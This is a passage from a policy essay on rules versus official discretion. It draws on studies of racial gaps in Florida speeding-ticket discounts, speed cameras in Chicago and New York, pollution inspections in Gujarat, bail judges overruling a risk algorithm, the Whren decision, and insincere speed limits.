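Minority officers in Florida discriminated less against minority drivers than white officers did. In Boston, however, *Detecting Racial Bias in Speed Discounting* (2010) found that minority officers were harsher than white officers on all drivers, and particularly on minority drivers. The Boston study had no strict officers whose tickets could show how fast drivers were actually going, so it could only compare groups of officers with one another. Its findings are still a reason not to assume that the Florida pattern holds elsewhere, or that hiring more minority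 officers would fix the problem everywhere.

Even when fines rise gradually with speed, officers can save drivers money by writing down a lower speed, as the Boston tickets show. Massachusetts charged $75 for anything up to 10 mph over the limit and $10 for each further mph, so the fine didn't jump at any speed. Officers still wrote more than 30% of tickets for exactly 10 mph over. One officer ticketed a man for driving 45 mph in a 35 zone and noted his real speed, 64, in the corner in case he went to court. The lower speed reduced his fine by $190.

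### Equal discounts or none

Much of Florida's 9-point gap comes from where officers work. The working paper estimates a difference of about 4 points between white and minority drivers in an average encounter at the same place and time. Most of the rest arises because the least lenient officers work disproportionately in counties with many minority drivers. Even if those officers treat everyone they stop identically, minority drivers as a group still get fewer discounts.

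Goncalves and Mello calculated that one obvious remedy, removing the 5% of officers who discriminated most, would barely narrow the gap. In the American Economic Association's *More than a few bad apples* (2021), Mello explains that very biased officers also tend to be very lenient, so minority drivers would lose discounts if those officers left. In Goncalves and Mello's model, moving lenient officers to areas with more minority drivers would close almost the whole gap, even if no officer behaved differently.

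The patrol could also forbid discounts and make officers write down the speed they saw. That would end this kind of discrimination, but it could cost Black and Hispanic drivers more than the discrimination does. Police in Florida write these drivers about 240,000 tickets a year for going at least 9 mph over the limit. The working paper multiplies that number by the 4-point disadvantage and the $75 step, which gives a yearly cost of $720,000. If a quarter of the same tickets carry a discount, abolishing discounts would cost those drivers about $4.5 million a year, or six times as much, and White drivers would lose even more.

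Fining drivers equally for the same speed can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, if they were getting some of the leniency and now get none. The estimate ignores any effect of leniency on safety, and officers might respond by giving more warnings. A legislature that thinks $25 is the right fine for most of these drivers could raise the speed threshold for the $100 fine, so that everyone gets the lower fine without depending on the officer.

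### Speeds from drivers' phones

Ticket data include only drivers whom an officer decided to stop. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead started with location data that the ride-hailing company Lyft received from the phones of 222,838 of its drivers in Florida. They calculated each car's speed from the distance between location signals ten seconds apart, and matched the drivers to official records of speeding tickets. This gave them more than 19 million observations of cars' speeds that did not rely on a police officer.

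At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a ticket, and they paid 23 to 34% more in fines. The ranges reflect different ways of estimating the effect. The two increases are nearly the same size, so the extra fines must come almost entirely from extra tickets rather than larger fines per ticket. This is consistent with the highway patrol data, in which a 4-percentage-point disadvantage in getting a $75 discount adds an average of only $3 per ticket, on a bill of $135 or $205. If both studies are right, the decision to ticket a driver creates much more inequality than the speed an officer writes down.

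Aggarwal and colleagues had to predict most drivers' race. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), only 45.7% of the drivers were registered to vote in Florida and had stated their race on the voter rolls. The researchers used those drivers to train a model that predicted race from each driver's Lyft profile photo, name, home area and type of phone. The model must have misclassified some drivers. If its errors were unrelated to ticketing, they would mix the two groups and make the measured gap too small.

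The sample is large but contains only about 1,400 speeding tickets, or one for every 160 drivers. Because tickets are so rare, an increase of a third is a small change in any one driver's yearly risk. The small number of tickets also makes it hard to examine particular counties or types of road. Lyft drivers have unusually strong reasons to avoid violations, so the gap among ordinary drivers could be larger or smaller.

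Before writing a ticket, an officer decides to stop the car and then decides against a warning. These figures combine the two decisions, so they can't show whether officers recognised drivers' race from the roadside or began to treat people differently only after walking up to the window.

Location signals also can't show whether two drivers going the same speed were equally dangerous. They don't record tailgating or phone use, which may have been an officer's reason for stopping one driver and not the other. Aggarwal and colleagues found no reliable difference between white and minority drivers in accidents or repeat violations, which counts against this explanation. They conclude that the likely cause is animus, meaning that some officers prefer to penalise minority drivers. The evidence for animus is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists, because it relies on ruling out other explanations,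 and officers could have other motives that neither accidents nor repeat violations would reveal.

### Chicago's cameras

If officers cause the inequality, a camera that measures the speed of every passing car should reduce it. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) compared speed cameras with police stops in Chicago, where such stops are frequent.

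To do this, they needed to know who was driving on each street. They used mobile phone location data from about 46 million trips in the Chicago region and estimated each traveller's race from the census block group, a small neighbourhood unit, associated with that traveller. If a block group is 80% Black, a method like this gives a trip by one of its residents an 80% chance of being a Black person's trip. The estimates should be reasonable for a busy road, but they will be wrong where the racial mix of drivers differs from that of residents, such as in a mixed area where one group owns most of the cars.

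Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, reports that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of police stops. On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers received about half of the camera tickets but accounted for less than 20% of the stops.

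The shares are easier to compare as rates. If half the drivers get 54% of the tickets, a driver in that half is about 1.2 times (54 ÷ 46) as likely to get one as a driver in the other half. For the police stops, the ratio is about 2.3 (70 ÷ 30).

Levinson, who worked on the study, calls cameras "equal opportunity ticketers". Xu and colleagues are more careful, and report that Black drivers were more likely than others to receive camera tickets too. A speed camera doesn't choose cars by looking at the drivers, so an official's prejudice at the roadside can't explain the ratio of 1.2, which presumably reflects differences in speed, errors in the estimated share of Black drivers, or both.

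The ratio of 2.3 doesn't measure prejudice alone either, because officers stop cars for many reasons. More than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned licence plates, registration or equipment, and some stops are pretexts for investigating something else. Speed cameras ticket drivers only for speeding. It is fair to conclude that the drivers ticketed by speed cameras in Chicago matched the people on the road much more closely than the drivers stopped by police did. The Lyft data, though from another state, are more direct evidence of how Chicago's police would have treated the same speeding drivers.

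### Where the cameras go

Xu and colleagues compared tickets with traffic on roads that already had cameras, so their result does not show whether the city put the cameras in the right places. Suppose two districts have equally many drivers who speed equally often and mostly drive near home. If the city installs three cameras in one district and one in the other, the first will get three-quarters of the tickets, even though every camera works perfectly and tickets speeders regardless of race.

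In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues used data on driving in ten US cities and found that the time people spent speeding was almost uncorrelated with a neighbourhood's racial makeup. Yet in several of the cities, police patrols concentrated speed enforcement in small areas that didn't resemble the city as a whole. After adjusting for driving behaviour, they found more enforcement in neighbourhoods with larger non-white populations in Mesa, and more in those with larger white populations in Houston. On average across the ten cities, enforcement leaned moderately towards non-white neighbourhoods. Officials choosing camera sites could repeat any of these patterns and make them permanent.

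Local governments can have a financial incentive to put speed cameras in the wrong places. In school zones with automated enforcement, Florida sets a flat fine of $100, of which $77 goes to the county or city. A local government that wants revenue would look for places where many people speed, which may not be where speeding hurts the most people. Florida's highway patrol officers have no such stake in the fines they impose.

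Supporters of cameras usually reply that the public can check where cameras are placed. A resident can list the cameras, compare their locations with crash records and ask the council to explain any differences. An officer makes thousands of choices about whom to stop, most of which leave no record. Researchers needed Lyft's location data to detect the pattern in Florida, whereas residents could question camera placement with only a list of addresses. Aggarwal and colleagues favour cameras as a way to reduce selective enforcement, provided the cameras are "appropriately located".

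This is a good reply, but the fact that something can be checked doesn't mean anyone will check it. Gujarat's regulator could have discovered the false pollution readings for years but didn't look. A city that wants to defend its cameras could use the method of Cai and colleagues and publish how much speeding happens in each district alongside how many tickets the cameras there issue.

### Fast roads

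Even if cameras are spread evenly, residents of one district could get more tickets because its roads encourage speeding. If a city has built more wide, straight roads through poorer neighbourhoods and posted the usual limit, residents there will exceed it more often without being more reckless than other people.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Among drivers ticketed by strict officers in Florida, minority drivers were going 1.5 mph faster than white drivers, but the difference fell to 0.4 mph once Goncalves and Mello adjusted for county and other characteristics. Most of the drop came from adjusting for county, because minority drivers tended to drive where police stopped everyone at higher speeds. That fits the objection, although it could also mean that officers in those counties ignore slower speeders. The finding that speeding had little to do with neighbourhood makeup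 in ten cities is evidence against the objection, but it describes neighbourhoods in general, and a single badly designed avenue can produce many tickets.

Supporters of cameras can answer that a fast road through a neighbourhood endangers the people who live there. If people speed more there and pedestrians die as a result, treating people equally according to the danger they cause would require more tickets per resident, and the residents receive most of the protection. Levinson reports that cameras have substantially reduced fatal and serious crashes where cities installed them, including in Chicago.

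That answer fails when the road is wide, empty and fairly safe at the speeds people drive, because drivers are then paying fines for how an engineer designed the road. It is also incomplete when the road is dangerous, because narrowing the lanes would slow everyone down, even drivers who can easily afford the tickets, without fining anyone. A camera that keeps issuing many tickets at the same spot is a sign that the road needs rebuilding.

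### Flat fines

The last objection is that the same fine punishes people with lower incomes more heavily. A $100 ticket takes 10% of a $1,000 paycheque and 2% of a $5,000 one.

In Florida, paying a ticket late could lead to penalties far greater than the ticket itself. Goncalves and Mello report in their appendix that, during the period they studied, drivers had thirty days to pay, and the state immediately suspended the licence of anyone who missed the deadline. Driving on a suspended licence was a misdemeanour with a fine of at least $300 and possible jail time. Contesting the ticket carried a $75 court fee, as much as a driver could save by having a charge of 10 mph over the limit reduced to 9.

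The burden probably differs by race as well as by income. The same appendix estimates drivers' incomes roughly, from the averages in their home zip codes, and finds that white drivers earned about $15,100 more than Black drivers and $8,700 more than Hispanic drivers. White drivers were also more likely to pay straight away. It is uncertain how many people cannot pay. The state's court clerks estimated that drivers paid more than 90% of traffic fines on time, while Goncalves and Mello, using a cautious method, could confirm only 63% from the court records. Neither figure separates drivers who couldn't pay from those who forgot or refused.

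One reply is that police tickets carry flat fines too, so the objection to flat fines applies to the fine schedule rather than to cameras. An automated ticket can also cost less. A driver going 15 mph over the limit in a Florida school zone owes $300 if stopped by an officer, because the ordinary fine doubles there, but $100 if the ticket is automated.

But an officer, unlike a camera, can take pity on a driver. A Boston officer told the *Globe* that he rarely fined elderly drivers, whom he presumed to be on fixed incomes. Such leniency would help answer the objection if it generally reached people who were short of money. Florida's officers, however, gave fewer discounts to minority drivers, who came from poorer areas on average, so their leniency did not favor the drivers whom flat fines hurt most. Unequal ticketing also leads to unequal insurance costs, because insurers usually raise premiums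 after a speeding ticket.

States can soften flat fines without returning discretion to officers. Florida's courts must let drivers who prove financial hardship work off a traffic penalty through community service, normally credited at the federal minimum wage. At $7.25 an hour, working off a $100 fine takes nearly 14 hours, which is hard for someone with two jobs.

Finland ties larger speeding fines to income, which avoids that hearing. This works with cameras because the camera only has to measure speed, and tax records supply the income. Two drivers with different incomes then receive different fines for the same speed. A legislature that adopts such fines has to decide whether equal treatment for the same speed means paying the same amount or the same share of a month's income.

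## Whether officials use discretion well

The main argument for discretion is that officials can consider relevant facts that a rule ignores. For example, a police officer can often distinguish a driver rushing to an emergency room from one who simply enjoys speed, which a speed camera can't do. The argument assumes that officials notice such facts, share the law's aim, and use the facts to make decisions that serve that aim better than the rule would. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because an official may be well informed but have some other purpose, or mean well but judge badly.

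### What a regulator knows

Some of the best evidence that officials have useful knowledge comes from Gujarat's pollution regulator, which let auditors file invented readings for years. The regulator has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules require, so its staff choose which ones to visit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what happens when a regulator's staff can't choose which plants get extra inspections. They randomly assigned the extra inspections to 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, each of the 481 was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year.

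Inspections of these plants more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, some plants that would have been just over the limit moved to just under it, but there was no large reduction among other plants. The extra inspections found many more plants polluting at one or two times the limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times. The regulator punished only the extreme cases, sometimes by shutting a plant down, so an average plant faced little risk of punishment however often it was inspected.

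The regulator already knew about many of the extreme polluters and was visiting them often. It found such plants at a higher rate when it chose where to inspect than when visits were random, which is direct evidence that its staff had useful knowledge about which plants to inspect.

The value of that knowledge is harder to measure because the experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose them. Duflo and colleagues separated the two effects with a model in which the regulator receives a rough signal of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They estimate that half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

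This estimate assumes that the regulator is trying to reduce pollution. An inspector who visited the dirtiest plants because they could pay the largest bribes might appear just as well informed. The inspectors' information was also poor in absolute terms, since they judged a plant's pollution for the whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would lower emissions.

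The inspectors also chose only which plants to visit. The legal limit for a smokestack was the same at every plant. The experiment therefore supports giving officials discretion over how to use scarce inspections, but it provides little evidence on whether they should decide what counts as pollution.

### What Florida's officers are trying to do

The Florida Highway Patrol's handbook tells officers to "take the enforcement action they deem necessary to ensure the safety" of motorists. If officers followed it, they would reduce the fine for drivers who would be just as safe without the full amount, and charge the full fine to those who would drive more safely because of it.

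Goncalves and Mello studied police discretion and public safety using 1,693,457 speeding tickets that 1,960 officers wrote between 2007 and 2016. A discounted ticket is for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the speed at which the fine jumps. A full ticket is for 10 to 29 mph over and costs about $125 more on average. They first circulated the study in September 2023, and the 2025 version has the same main results.

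Officers fine worse drivers more heavily, so simply comparing drivers who paid more with those who paid less would be misleading. In the raw data, each extra $100 in fines is associated with a 3.6-percentage-point higher chance of another offence within a year.

Goncalves and Mello instead treated the differences between officers as a natural experiment. They scored each officer's strictness by the share of the officer's other tickets that were not discounted. They compared drivers ticketed by strict officers with drivers ticketed by lenient ones in the same county and month and on the same kind of shift. If chance mostly determines which officer a driver meets, later differences between the two groups come from the difference in fines.

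Although officers aren't randomly assigned to drivers, the drivers ticketed by strict officers and those ticketed by lenient ones had similar records in the two years before the ticket. Their records diverged only afterward.

The extra $125 cut the chance of any new traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points. The chance of another speeding offence fell by 1.4 points, or 8.5%. The chance of a crash fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points, though that estimate is less certain. The effect on offences faded after about a year. Drivers in both groups faced the same penalties for a future offence, so the change in behaviour came from the experience of paying more.

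### Who gets the discount

That result shows that fines matter, but not whether officers give them to the right people. To find that out, Goncalves and Mello had to estimate how drivers who got discounts would have behaved without them, and how drivers who didn't get discounts would have behaved with them.

The missing figures come from officers at the extremes. Drivers stopped by officers who never give discounts show how many people would reoffend if everyone paid in full, and those stopped by officers who discount nearly every ticket show how many would reoffend if nobody did. Few officers are that lenient, so Goncalves and Mello fitted a curve to all the officers and used the values at its ends. Subtracting the reoffending actually observed in each group of drivers gives the rest of the table.

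| Drivers | Share of all drivers | Reoffend within a year after a discount | Reoffend within a year after a full fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who got a discount | 34% | 32.5% | 30.2% |
| Those who paid in full | 66% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 35.5% | 34.3% |

With officers giving discounts as they did, 35.1% of drivers reoffended. Ending discounts would lower that rate by 0.78 points, or 2.2%, to 34.3%. If every driver got a discount, the rate would be 35.5%, and moving them all to full fines would reduce it by 3.4%. The reduction from ending discounts is smaller because two-thirds of drivers already pay in full.

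Of the 172,000 or so drivers ticketed in a typical year, ending discounts would stop about 1,300 from reoffending. (The paper puts the yearly cost at about 4,000 offences, but that seems to apply the 2.3-point effect on drivers who got discounts to everyone.)

About half of the 0.78 points would have remained even if officers had chosen at random which drivers to spare. Charging the third of drivers who got discounts in full would then have cut reoffending by about a third of the average effect of 1.2 points, or 0.41 points. The other 0.37 points arise because officers gave discounts to the drivers whose reoffending a full fine would have reduced most. A full fine would have cut their reoffending by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.6 points among the drivers who paid it.

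Only the 0.37 is evidence against the officers' judgement, because the 0.41 is the effect of charging people more, which a legislature could achieve by raising the lower fine. The 0.37 is still a bad result for a system that relies on judgement. On these estimates, a lottery that gave out the same number of discounts would have prevented about twice as much reoffending as the officers did.

The same figures show that officers could deter more offending by giving discounts to different drivers. Goncalves and Mello calculate that if officers had charged the full fine to every driver who got a discount, and given the same number of discounts to drivers they charged in full, they would have achieved 83% of the deterrence available from fining everyone in full. The officers' actual choices achieved about a third of it.

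The estimate of how badly officers choose is imprecise. The standard errors are 0.7 for the 0.6-point effect and 0.9 for the 2.3-point effect. In some versions of the analysis, the difference between the two effects could plausibly be due to chance. A second method gives a much firmer result, but it assumes that all officers rank drivers in the same order. It is safer to conclude that officers show no sign of directing full fines at the drivers who would respond to them than that they reliably do the opposite.

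### Deterrence and desert

The officers were good at recognising risky drivers, even among people with no ticket in the past two years, so ignorance doesn't seem to be their main problem. Without a full fine, 37.1% of the drivers they chose to charge in full would have reoffended, compared with 32.5% of those they spared.

Officers also considered more than speed when giving discounts. Drivers who paid in full had been going 19.1 mph over the limit on average, and drivers who got discounts 18.2. If officers had looked only at speed, the averages would have been 21.5 and 14.8. Speed explains about 15% of the difference in reoffending between the two groups, and a driver's sex, race, age and recent record explain perhaps 30 to 45%. Much of the difference must therefore come from what officers saw or heard at the roadside.

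Goncalves and Mello think officers use this information to decide who deserves the full fine. A driver who argues may seem to deserve it more than one hurrying to a hospital, but may also be one whom no fine will change. This fits other research they review, including a 2005 study of 151 traffic stops in which Schafer and Mastrofski found no officer who gave deterrence as the reason for a penalty. Officers more often said that the driver should have known better, or cited their own sense of justice. Officers may give discounts to stay out of traffic court, but Goncalves and Mello found little sign that this determines who gets them.

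This is why they don't call the practice wrong. Punishing the worst drivers most heavily may be a legitimate aim of law enforcement, and the public may want it. But they find that this idea of fairness leads to more crashes. They value the crashes that a full fine would prevent at $225 for each driver now spared, against about $11 in extra court time and $12 in harm to the driver's finances. The crash estimate behind the $225 is only marginally significant, so the true figure could be much lower.

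Their restraint is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify the officers' discretion. If Florida wanted drivers with bad records to pay more, the legislature could write that into the fine schedule, because a court can look up past tickets as easily as it can a driver's speed. Officers add something only when they respond to facts the schedule can't include, such as a driver's attitude. Officers are also most likely to disagree about those facts, which leave room for the racial gap in discounts.

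The study also covers only one kind of discretion. It doesn't measure how well officers choose whom to stop or whom to let off with a warning, and they may use discretion better in those decisions.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In Florida, it is hard to separate officers' skill from their aims. Bail hearings make this easier because the law gives judges a narrow aim, which is to release most defendants before trial while limiting how many fail to appear in court or get arrested for a new crime. Judges may not, for example, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt.

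*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk from recorded facts and recommends release or detention. The judge also sees the defendant and can overrule the recommendation.

A judge may overrule the algorithm out of a general preference for releasing more people, which isn't an error of prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get arrested. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores, 12 might have done so. The judge's choices then raised the misconduct rate from 15% to 17.5%. (These numbers are invented, but the real difference was about the same size.)

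Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so the defendants released by the most lenient judges include people whom other judges would have detained, and their behavior can be observed. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from this pattern to estimate how defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained would have behaved. Several methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

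On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

The judges who used discretion well had similar politics, demographics and years of experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, but differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

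Angelova and colleagues showed this by building a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm imitating them, so whatever else they noticed in court was helping. The worse judges did worse than the algorithm imitating them, so they would have decided better by ignoring everything that wasn't in the file.

In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the others gave far more weight to race and other demographic facts. In their cases, these other judges put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also detained many more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Such reactions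 are examples of noise, in the sense used in the earlier comparison between rules and officials.

Judges may act on other motives even when the law gives them a narrow aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges risk less when they follow a recommendation, perhaps because they can blame it if the decision goes wrong.

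The algorithm combines many facts about each defendant, so it is closer to Diver's detailed tables for pilots than to the age-60 limit. A judge who does worse than the algorithm might still do better than a crude cutoff, such as detaining everyone with a previous conviction. The study's 90% figure therefore supports only a detailed rule over most judges' exceptions to it, and it comes from one city.

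### New York's cameras

Speed cameras enforce speed limits without any judgement about drivers. In *Can speed cameras make streets safer?*, Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck (2025) measured the effects of speed cameras in New York City, which introduced about 2,000 of them in stages between 2014 and 2023.

Because the cameras started at different times, the researchers could compare changes in collisions near active cameras with changes elsewhere over the same months. This helped separate the cameras' effect from any general decline in collisions. The researchers combined records of 700,000 collisions and 200,000 injuries with 18 million tickets.

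Over the first seven months, collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16%. The study also gives monthly declines of 5% and 2.5%, which match these totals if they compound (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 and 0.975⁷ ≈ 0.84). Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025) reports that the reductions apply within 900 feet of the intersections and that speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month. Effects were largest in Manhattan, in Brooklyn and where traffic was heaviest.

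Other studies suggest a smaller effect on crashes. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that New York's cameras reduced crashes by 14% and speeding violations by 75% between 2019 and 2021. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) estimates a 15% reduction at camera sites in England. A new city programme would probably reduce crashes by closer to 15% than 30%.

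New York's cameras operate only in school zones, and the collision data include only crashes reported to the police. More importantly, the study compares cameras with no cameras, so it doesn't show that a camera does better than an officer standing at the same corner.

But it does show that enforcement can prevent many crashes without anyone deciding which speeders deserve a ticket. Cameras probably make up for their lack of judgement by catching more violations. Goncalves and Mello point out that research on crime has found clearer effects from raising the chance of getting caught than from raising the penalty. Officers can stop only a few drivers, however good their judgement. Florida's highway patrol writes 150,000 to 200,000 speeding tickets a year statewide, while New York's cameras averaged about 1.8 million a year in one city.

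### When discretion helps

Feedback may explain why the inspectors in Gujarat chose better than the troopers in Florida. An inspector who suspects a plant takes a reading, and the result shows whether the suspicion was right. A trooper who gives a discount hears about it if the driver contests the ticket, but the patrol doesn't report whether the driver later crashed. Goncalves and Mello found that officers with more than about eight years' experience chose no better than newer ones, as one would expect if they never learned of their mistakes. Bail judges do hear about some failures, but the ones they remember are dramatic single cases, which seem to make the weaker judges worse. A yearly report on what happened to everyone they released might help more.

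Discretion is also more useful when the relevant facts are hard to write into a rule. A legislature can add a driver's past tickets to a fine schedule, but it can't easily add how a defendant seems to be coping with an addiction, which is the kind of fact the better judges used. Unfortunately, such facts are also hard for a supervisor to check, so dishonest officials are often hardest to catch where honest, skilled ones add most to a rule. In Delhi, the only requirement agents could always get around depended on an examiner's impression of someone's driving.

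A court could try to give discretion only to judges who use it well. Angelova and colleagues suggest that most decision-makers might do better to follow the algorithm strictly, while the most skilled could improve on it. Since experience and politics don't identify the skilled judges, the court would have to look at results over many cases. With a misconduct rate of about 16%, the rate among 200 released defendants varies by roughly 2.6 percentage points through luck, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. With 1,000 defendants, it still varies by about 1.2 points. A new judge could therefore overrule the algorithm for years before the court knew whether to allow it.

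Finally, choosing whom to check is most valuable when officials can check only a few people. Gujarat has since tried to rely less on occasional inspections. In 2019 the regulator and a group of researchers started a market for particulate emissions in Surat and tested it in a randomised trial of 342 plants. Monitors recorded emissions continuously, and plants in the market had to hold permits to cover what they emitted. Pande and Ryan (2023), in *Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, report that those plants emitted 20 to 30% less than plants that stayed under the old rules. The cost of the permits presumably caused much of the reduction, but the regulator couldn't have charged for emissions it didn't measure. With a monitor on every smokestack, an inspector's hunch about which plant is dirtiest matters much less, though someone still has to decide which monitors to check for tampering.

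## Where discretion goes when the rule is fixed

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour pass a trooper on an interstate with a 65 mph limit, and 900 of them exceed it. The trooper has time to stop ten and may choose any of the 900. If the law instead required a reasonable speed, perhaps 50 of those drivers would be going fast enough for a court to find their speed unreasonable, and the trooper would have to choose from them.

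The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a bright line can give an officer more power than a standard if nearly everyone breaks it. The rule's precision makes the offence easy to prove, but it also makes the choice of driver hard to challenge. An officer who tickets someone for unreasonable speed may have to explain in court what was unreasonable about it, whereas one who stops a driver at 74 in a 65 zone needs only the radar reading and isn't asked about the other 899 cars.

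The comparison assumes that courts take the standard seriously. In Montana, two juries convicted Rudy Stanko although the trooper could fault only his speed, so a reasonable-speed law may not restrain officers much either. Under such a law, though, a driver can at least argue that the speed was reasonable. That argument doesn't help a driver who exceeded a fixed limit, even if the officer stopped the car for some other reason.

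### Stops made for another reason

One evening in June 1993, plain-clothes vice officers driving an unmarked car through an area of Washington, D.C., known for drugs noticed a truck with temporary plates and young occupants. It had been waiting at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. When the officers turned back towards it, the truck turned right without signalling and sped off. They caught up with it at a red light. One officer walked over and saw the passenger, Michael Whren, holding two bags of what looked like crack cocaine. The officer later said he had approached to warn the driver about traffic violations.

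A vice officer would not usually make this stop, because police regulations in Washington let plain-clothes officers in unmarked cars enforce traffic law only when a violation immediately threatened other people's safety. Whren and the driver, who were both Black, argued that traffic codes are so detailed that almost nobody can obey them fully, so police can stop almost anyone and might choose whom to stop by race. They wanted judges to ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given.

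In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is ordinarily reasonable under the Fourth Amendment if the officer has probable cause to believe that the driver broke a traffic law, whatever the officer's motive. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, added that he knew of no principle by which judges could decide when a code of law had become "so expansive and so commonly violated" that breaking it no longer justified a stop. Drivers who believe that an officer stopped them because of their race have to rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection instead.

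That remedy requires proof of intentional discrimination, which is hard to get from one stop. Goncalves and Mello could estimate bias among Florida's officers because most of them had written hundreds of tickets, but a driver who is stopped usually knows only about their own. Harris (1997), in *"Driving While Black" and All Other Traffic Offenses*, objected soon after the decision that any traffic violation now gave police the simplest kind of probable cause. Carbado and Feingold (2022) rewrote the judgment as an imaginary opinion in which Justice Marshall condemns both racially selective stops and stops that use a traffic violation as a pretext.

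*Whren* involved a standard as well as a bright-line rule. The driver broke a fairly exact rule by not signalling, but the officers also said that the truck had left at an "unreasonable" speed. Their power came largely from the number of traffic laws they could enforce. An essay at Cato Unbound traces that abundance to the years after 1910, when mass-produced cars filled the streets and local governments passed long lists of rules on speed, licences, headlights and mirrors. Respectable people broke these rules constantly, and police had to decide how to respond.

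Defenders of bright lines can reply that this is an objection to a badly chosen or badly enforced limit. On the imaginary interstate, the state could raise the limit to 80, so that only the fastest 50 drivers would be breaking it. Or it could install a camera and ticket all 900. Either change would take away most of the trooper's choice, and with a camera, no officer could use the speeding violation as an excuse to look inside the car.

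The reply is correct about speeding, though an officer who wanted to stop a particular car could still wait for a missed turn signal. But if a higher limit or full enforcement would solve the problem, the reply doesn't explain why so many places keep a low limit and enforce it against a few drivers.

### Posting 65 to get 74

Lawmakers may keep the speed limit low because they expect drivers to exceed it. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, calls a rule insincere when it demands something other than the behaviour its maker wants. In his example, a legislature posts a limit of 45 because it wants drivers to go 55 and expects them to do so, given how the police enforce the limit.

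The reasoning works with a 65 mph sign meant to produce 74. Suppose the fine is $10 for each mph over the limit, and stopping a driver and processing the ticket costs $90. Police who want the fine to cover the cost will ignore anyone less than 9 mph over. Drivers who know this, and who like to go as fast as they can without a ticket, will settle at 74. In general, if *b* is the posted limit, *e* the cost of enforcement and *m* the fine per mph, they will drive at

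*b* + *e* ÷ *m*

A legislature that wants 74 can try several combinations.

| Posted limit | Fine per mph over | Speed drivers choose |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | $10 | 83 |
| 74 | $90 | 75 |
| 65 | $10 | 74 |

The honest sign with the small fine fails by 9 mph. The honest sign with the large fine almost works, but a state would have to charge $90 for driving 1 mph over the limit, and voters, judges and officers tend to balk at large penalties for tiny violations. Gilbert mentions a New York street vendor who was fined $2,250 because his table was an inch too tall and two inches too close to a shop door. Lowering the limit raises the penalty at 74 mph without making the fine schedule look harsh. One New Jersey legislator apparently saw the connection, since he proposed lower speed limits after his bill to double speeding fines failed.

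This version works even if every driver understands it. Gilbert also describes a deceptive version, in which drivers misjudge what the authorities want. Consider a 65 mph sign, ignoring fines and assuming that drivers obey the sign after police stop them. Assume too that enforcement is as much of a burden to the police as having traffic 9 mph away from the speed they prefer. Police who really wanted 65 would act once traffic passed 74, so drivers who believe the sign will do 74. Police who secretly want 74 would tolerate anything up to 92, because enforcement would both burden them and slow traffic to 9 mph below the speed they want. An honest 74 sign would have produced 83. The deception therefore produces exactly the speed the police want if drivers believe the sign, but a worse speed than honesty would if they don't, and regular commuters are hard to fool.

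Some people also obey signs out of duty, so on the road meant for 74 they drive at 65 while everyone else passes them. Van Doren's *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* describes an interstate near his home in suburban Maryland where the limit is 55 and anyone driving that slowly would risk being hit from behind. Gilbert thinks such dutiful people may be rare, and that lawmakers may care more about speeding than about driving too slowly. Even if both are true, it is odd for a traffic law to endanger the most obedient drivers.

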